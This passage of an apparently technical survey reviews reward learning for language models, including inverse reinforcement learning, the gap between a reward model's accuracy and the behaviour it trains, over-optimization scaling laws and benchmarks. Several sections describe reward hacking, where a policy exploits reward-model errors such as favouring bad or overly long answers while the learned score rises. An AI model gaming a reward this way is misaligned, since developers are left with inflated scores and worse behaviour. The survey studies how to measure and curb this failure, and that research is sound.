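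In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people whose errors change because they are still learning. They assume either that the learner's average regret goes to zero or that its behaviour converges to an optimal softmax policy. Under each assumption, they prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward, or show that no guarantee is possible.

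### Rewards from demonstrations

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews how language models can also learn rewards from expert answers alone. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment. Adding a given word or fragment to a given text always produces the same new text, so there are no chance outcomes to account for and the path model of Ziebart and colleagues applies.

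The alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the expert's text as probable as possible. The two methods are identical if the reward can give any output any score and the analyst fits π(y|q) = π_ref(y|q) exp(r(q, y)/β)/Z(q) by maximum likelihood. Every policy that produces only outputs the reference policy can produce then corresponds to some reward, so the best fit is the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, which is also the goal of fine-tuning. Any advantage of inverse reinforcement learning must come from limits on the reward, from training on the model's own text, or from other uses of the reward.

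*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the last two. Its adversarial method, R-AIRL, trains a reward to score expert reasoning above the model's own, while training the model to raise its score. Fine-tuning trains a model only on the expert's steps, so one early mistake can lead to a situation that was not in its training data. R-AIRL trains the model on the situations that its own steps lead to.

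R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in most of the settings tested, on questions from school mathematics, medicine and a broad range of academic subjects. Using the reward to choose among sampled answers raised the share of correct first answers by up to 17.4 percentage points, and the reward located errors in reasoning with up to 86.1 percent accuracy. Although these figures are best cases, they support learning a reward more clearly than the comparison with fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning alone produces no score for ranking answers or finding the faulty step.

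Developers can learn rewards from demonstrations and comparisons together. Kim and colleagues keep only the rewards that fit both. In their simulations, adding comparisons to demonstrations brought the resulting policies closer to the optimal one, and comparisons that recorded the strength of preference helped more than those that recorded only which option was preferred.

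## Accurate rewards and poor behaviour in AI systems, 2022 to 2026

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred output higher. They then use it to train a language model, but a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce better behaviour, just as more accurate forecasts do not necessarily produce better decisions in predict-then-optimize. Errors can do more damage in a reward model, because training shifts the language model towards whichever outputs score highest, including those that score highly by mistake.

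### Small average errors and large regret

Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in three ways. A good answer has a true reward of 1, a fair one 0.5 and a bad one 0. The reference policy writes the bad answer once in 1,000 times and the other two equally often. A reward model scores the good and fair answers correctly but gives the bad one a score of 2. On the reference policy's outputs, its average error is only 0.002, and it ranks 99.6 percent of pairs of different answers correctly. But a policy that always chooses the highest-scoring answer will choose the bad one, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

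The table shows the result when developers maximize the learned reward minus a KL penalty of strength β.

| Penalty strength β | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 98% |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then collapses. This is *over-optimization*.

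A small enough average error would prevent this failure. Let ε be the average absolute error on the reference policy's outputs, and consider only policies that make no output more than C times as probable as the reference policy does. The average error on the outputs of any such policy is at most Cε. The policy with the highest learned reward has a regret of at most 2Cε relative to the policy with the highest true reward, because the error for each of the two policies is at most Cε. Always giving the bad answer requires C = 1,000, and with ε = 0.002 the bound is 4, which is too large to guarantee anything. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. Most possible outputs of a language model are far rarer than one in 1,000, so the accuracy required for them is out of reach.

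### Angles between rewards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation of over-optimization in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the true and learned rewards as two directions in the polytope of occupancy measures. They measure the angle between these directions after removing the part of each reward that does not affect how policies rank, such as a shaping reward. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies identically.

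For example, suppose the average usefulness u of a model's answers can range from 0 to 1 and their average length l from 0 to 10. The true reward is u − 0.2l and the learned reward is u + l, so the angle between them is 56 degrees. Training that follows the steepest increase in the learned reward raises u and l equally until u reaches its limit, where the true reward is 0.8. After that, only length can grow, and the true reward eventually falls to −1. When the angle is below 90 degrees, training helps at first, but it changes direction each time the policy reaches a limit, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

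Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this geometry. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop once the learned reward's rise per unit of distance travelled in the polytope falls below sin θ times the length of the learned reward vector. In the example, this threshold is 0.83 × √2 = 1.18. The learned reward rises at a rate of 1.41 before the corner and 1 after it, so training stops at the corner, where the true reward is highest.

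They tested the theory on small decision processes, including grids and random networks of states. They drew pairs of rewards at random, then blended them to vary the angle between them. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it does not estimate how often learned rewards fail. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a limit on the angle, which developers have to guess or estimate from expert judgments if they cannot observe the true reward.

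### Outputs that raters seldom compared

Maximum likelihood can give a good estimate of the reward and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. Raters compare A with B thousands of times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. When C wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward that the analyst allows, and the policy chooses C. Collecting more comparisons of A with B does not reduce the expected regret below 0.27.

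Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that, for rewards linear in known features, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true reward if the measure of error gives more weight to differences that the data often test. But they also give an example with four actions in which the policy based on that estimate has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any sample size above one.

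Their remedy is *pessimism*. The analyst finds all the rewards that are plausible given the data and picks the policy whose worst plausible return, relative to a reference point, is highest. In the example, the data establish A's lead over B precisely but contain little information about C, so the pessimistic policy chooses A. In the four-action problem, its regret shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The data must cover the features of a good policy, but not every action. The analysis also gives a finite-sample bound for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

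The exact method cannot be applied directly to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest the KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near outputs that the data cover. Experiments only partly support this suggestion.

### Measuring over-optimization

Using human ratings to measure a true reward thousands of times is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out a tenth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized language models against these smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

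They used two kinds of optimization. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, and reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants (β is not the penalty strength here). For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 outputs and then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

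The decline in true reward requires errors that grow where scores are highest, like the mistake about the bad answer. Random error alone does not explain it. If each learned reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, choosing a high score partly selects for positive noise, so the true reward tends to be lower than the score. But the true reward still rises on average, by a fraction of the rise in the learned reward.

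In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A pessimistic method ought to do more, by steering training towards outputs whose rewards are well established.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

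A newer scaling law adds the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible outputs as independent normal variables with standard deviation s. They prove that the average gain over the initial policy is at most

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that an output is relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the largest of N normal variables exceeds their mean by at most about s√(2 log N). Under this law, ten times as much data justifies adding only about 2.3 to the KL budget.

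Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent. The trend persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels. But they used the gold score to choose the best n for each reward model, which a developer with human raters could not do.

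Over-optimization does not occur in the theory behind the law. To show that the bound is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues score outputs by the posterior mean of the reward, so a policy's average score equals its expected true reward. An output that nobody compared gets the average score instead of an extrapolated one, so optimizing harder may not help but does no harm on average. The decline in practice comes from reward models that give confident scores to unfamiliar outputs.

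### Benchmark scores and trained models

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark from 1,865 prompts, most of them written by people and not previously released. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored more than 100 reward models and found that benchmark accuracy predicted performance well in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning with PPO, accuracy was useful but not enough on its own for choosing a reward model. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different model families, even if the reward model had a high score.

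In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested the link in reinforcement learning more directly. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 13 reward models, but the pattern was similar on a second set of prompts and with a GPT model as the judge.

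One failure involves reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with nearly equal accuracy, and used Gemini 3 Pro to check how often the models chose correctly for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it used bullet points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct for wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct for wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
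|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The same language model was trained once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The learned reward rose steadily both times, but average scores on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Because these tests measure performance on tasks, the result does not depend on a gold reward model. However, the comparison covers only one pair of reward models, and they differ in more than the reasons behind their judgements.

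Better benchmarks may narrow the gap between reward accuracy and behaviour. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models reflect individual users' preferences. It reports that its scores correlate with results from best-of-n sampling and PPO much better than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Accurate rewards that are nearly trivial

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still be poor for training. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, change the policy in small steps that raise the average reward. Suppose a policy writes the better of two outputs with probability p, and the reward gap between them is g. The slope of the average reward with respect to the log odds of the better output is gp(1 − p). If the gap is 0.01 instead of 1, the ranking is still perfect, but the slope is 100 times smaller.

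Such a reward is close to the trivial objective f(q), which gives every output to a prompt the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this closeness by *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over the current policy's outputs. In the example it is g²p(1 − p). They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this bound tenfold.

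Rescaling the reward would fix the two-output example, but not every case. A reward model may give widely different scores to outputs that the policy almost never produces and nearly identical scores to the rest. Its overall scale is then normal, but the reward is almost trivial for this policy. Normalization failed to exclude shaping rewards in a similar way. The same reward model may separate another policy's outputs well, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every language model.

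Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a data set. They made a sixth by compressing the differences in the true reward without changing how it ranked outputs. The table shows the models trained on the two extreme mixtures, along with the compressed and true rewards, all on the same overall scale.

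| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on existing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on existing outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the small set of rewards included one designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gains from learned rewards levelled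 off sooner and could reverse.

An error in the reward can also speed up training. Shang and colleagues show that each output's log-weight in a simple softmax policy grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.62, so the mediocre output's log-weight initially grows about 18 times as fast as the best one's. The policy can then produce almost nothing but the mediocre output for a long time. Wrongly scoring that output at −1 prevents this delay.

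A similar effect appeared when a language model was trained to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each constraint satisfied could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both.

These delays come from training in small steps. Best-of-n sampling avoids them because it uses only the order of the scores, as an exact solver does in predict-then-optimize.

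### Where the comparison with predict-then-optimize ends

A navigation company can train on recorded travel times, but a developer of language models never observes the true reward. Collecting more ratings provides more comparisons, but these include any errors the raters make. The experiments above could measure regret only because they treated another model as the true reward.

The feasible set differs too. A travel-time forecast ranks a known set of routes, and choosing a route today does not usually change that set tomorrow. Reinforcement learning changes which outputs a language model writes, so they become less like the outputs on which the developers measured the learned reward's accuracy. Small forecast errors do harm mainly when routes have nearly equal travel times, but optimizing a learned reward can lead to the outputs where its errors are largest.

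*Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) relaxes one of these assumptions by studying a learner that gets only partial feedback, which depends on the decisions it makes. The learner uses this feedback both to estimate costs and to improve its policy. The guarantee is weaker as a result. Training approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, but that policy may not be the best one. The feasible set is still known, and the feedback does not come from fallible raters.

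### Training rewards for the decisions they induce

Developers cannot train on regret itself, so they have tried to improve rewards on the outputs the policy is likely to produce. One way is to collect comparisons of the policy's own outputs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this raised reward variance and accuracy on those outputs but lowered accuracy on other outputs. Reward models that were accurate only on existing outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

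One round of collection may not be enough, because the policy keeps changing. In the three-answer example, only 0.2 percent of the original pairs would compare a bad answer with a better one. After training with β = 0.2, 34 percent of new pairs would, and raters would quickly expose the mistake. Repeated collection thus uses over-optimization to find errors, provided that raters can recognize the bad answers and that nobody relies on the model in the meantime. Zhu and colleagues' theory suggests also choosing pairs whose difference the existing data cover worst. Aouad and colleagues assume in their theorem that the pairs are chosen in advance, and they leave adaptive collection to future work.

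Lai and colleagues instead rewarded their reward model only when it chose the right answer and its reasons matched a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a version with 14 billion parameters was right for the wrong reasons 29.2 percent of the time, compared with 46.9 percent for one trained on the choices alone. Accuracy hardly changed, at 76.3 and 75.5 percent, but the language models trained with the new reward model were consistently better. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the match, so the reward model may reproduce Gemini's mistakes.

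Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a ranking error if all the worse outputs score below the policy's current average, since training would rarely favour them. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4. For sequential problems, *DT²* (2026) trains a simulated environment to rank a set of candidate policies correctly, whereas most earlier decision-focused methods were designed so that the best policy in the simulation would do well in reality. Correct ranking is close to what developers need from a reward model, but *DT²* learns an environment rather than a reward.

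Pessimism can be applied to neural networks by penalizing uncertainty. A common method is to train several reward models and lower the score of any output on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles and other pessimistic adjustments reduce over-optimization. This evidence includes a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors, who state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Disagreement reveals only errors that the models do not share. If raters consistently favour longer answers, every model in the ensemble learns to favour them too, and the penalty does not correct this error.
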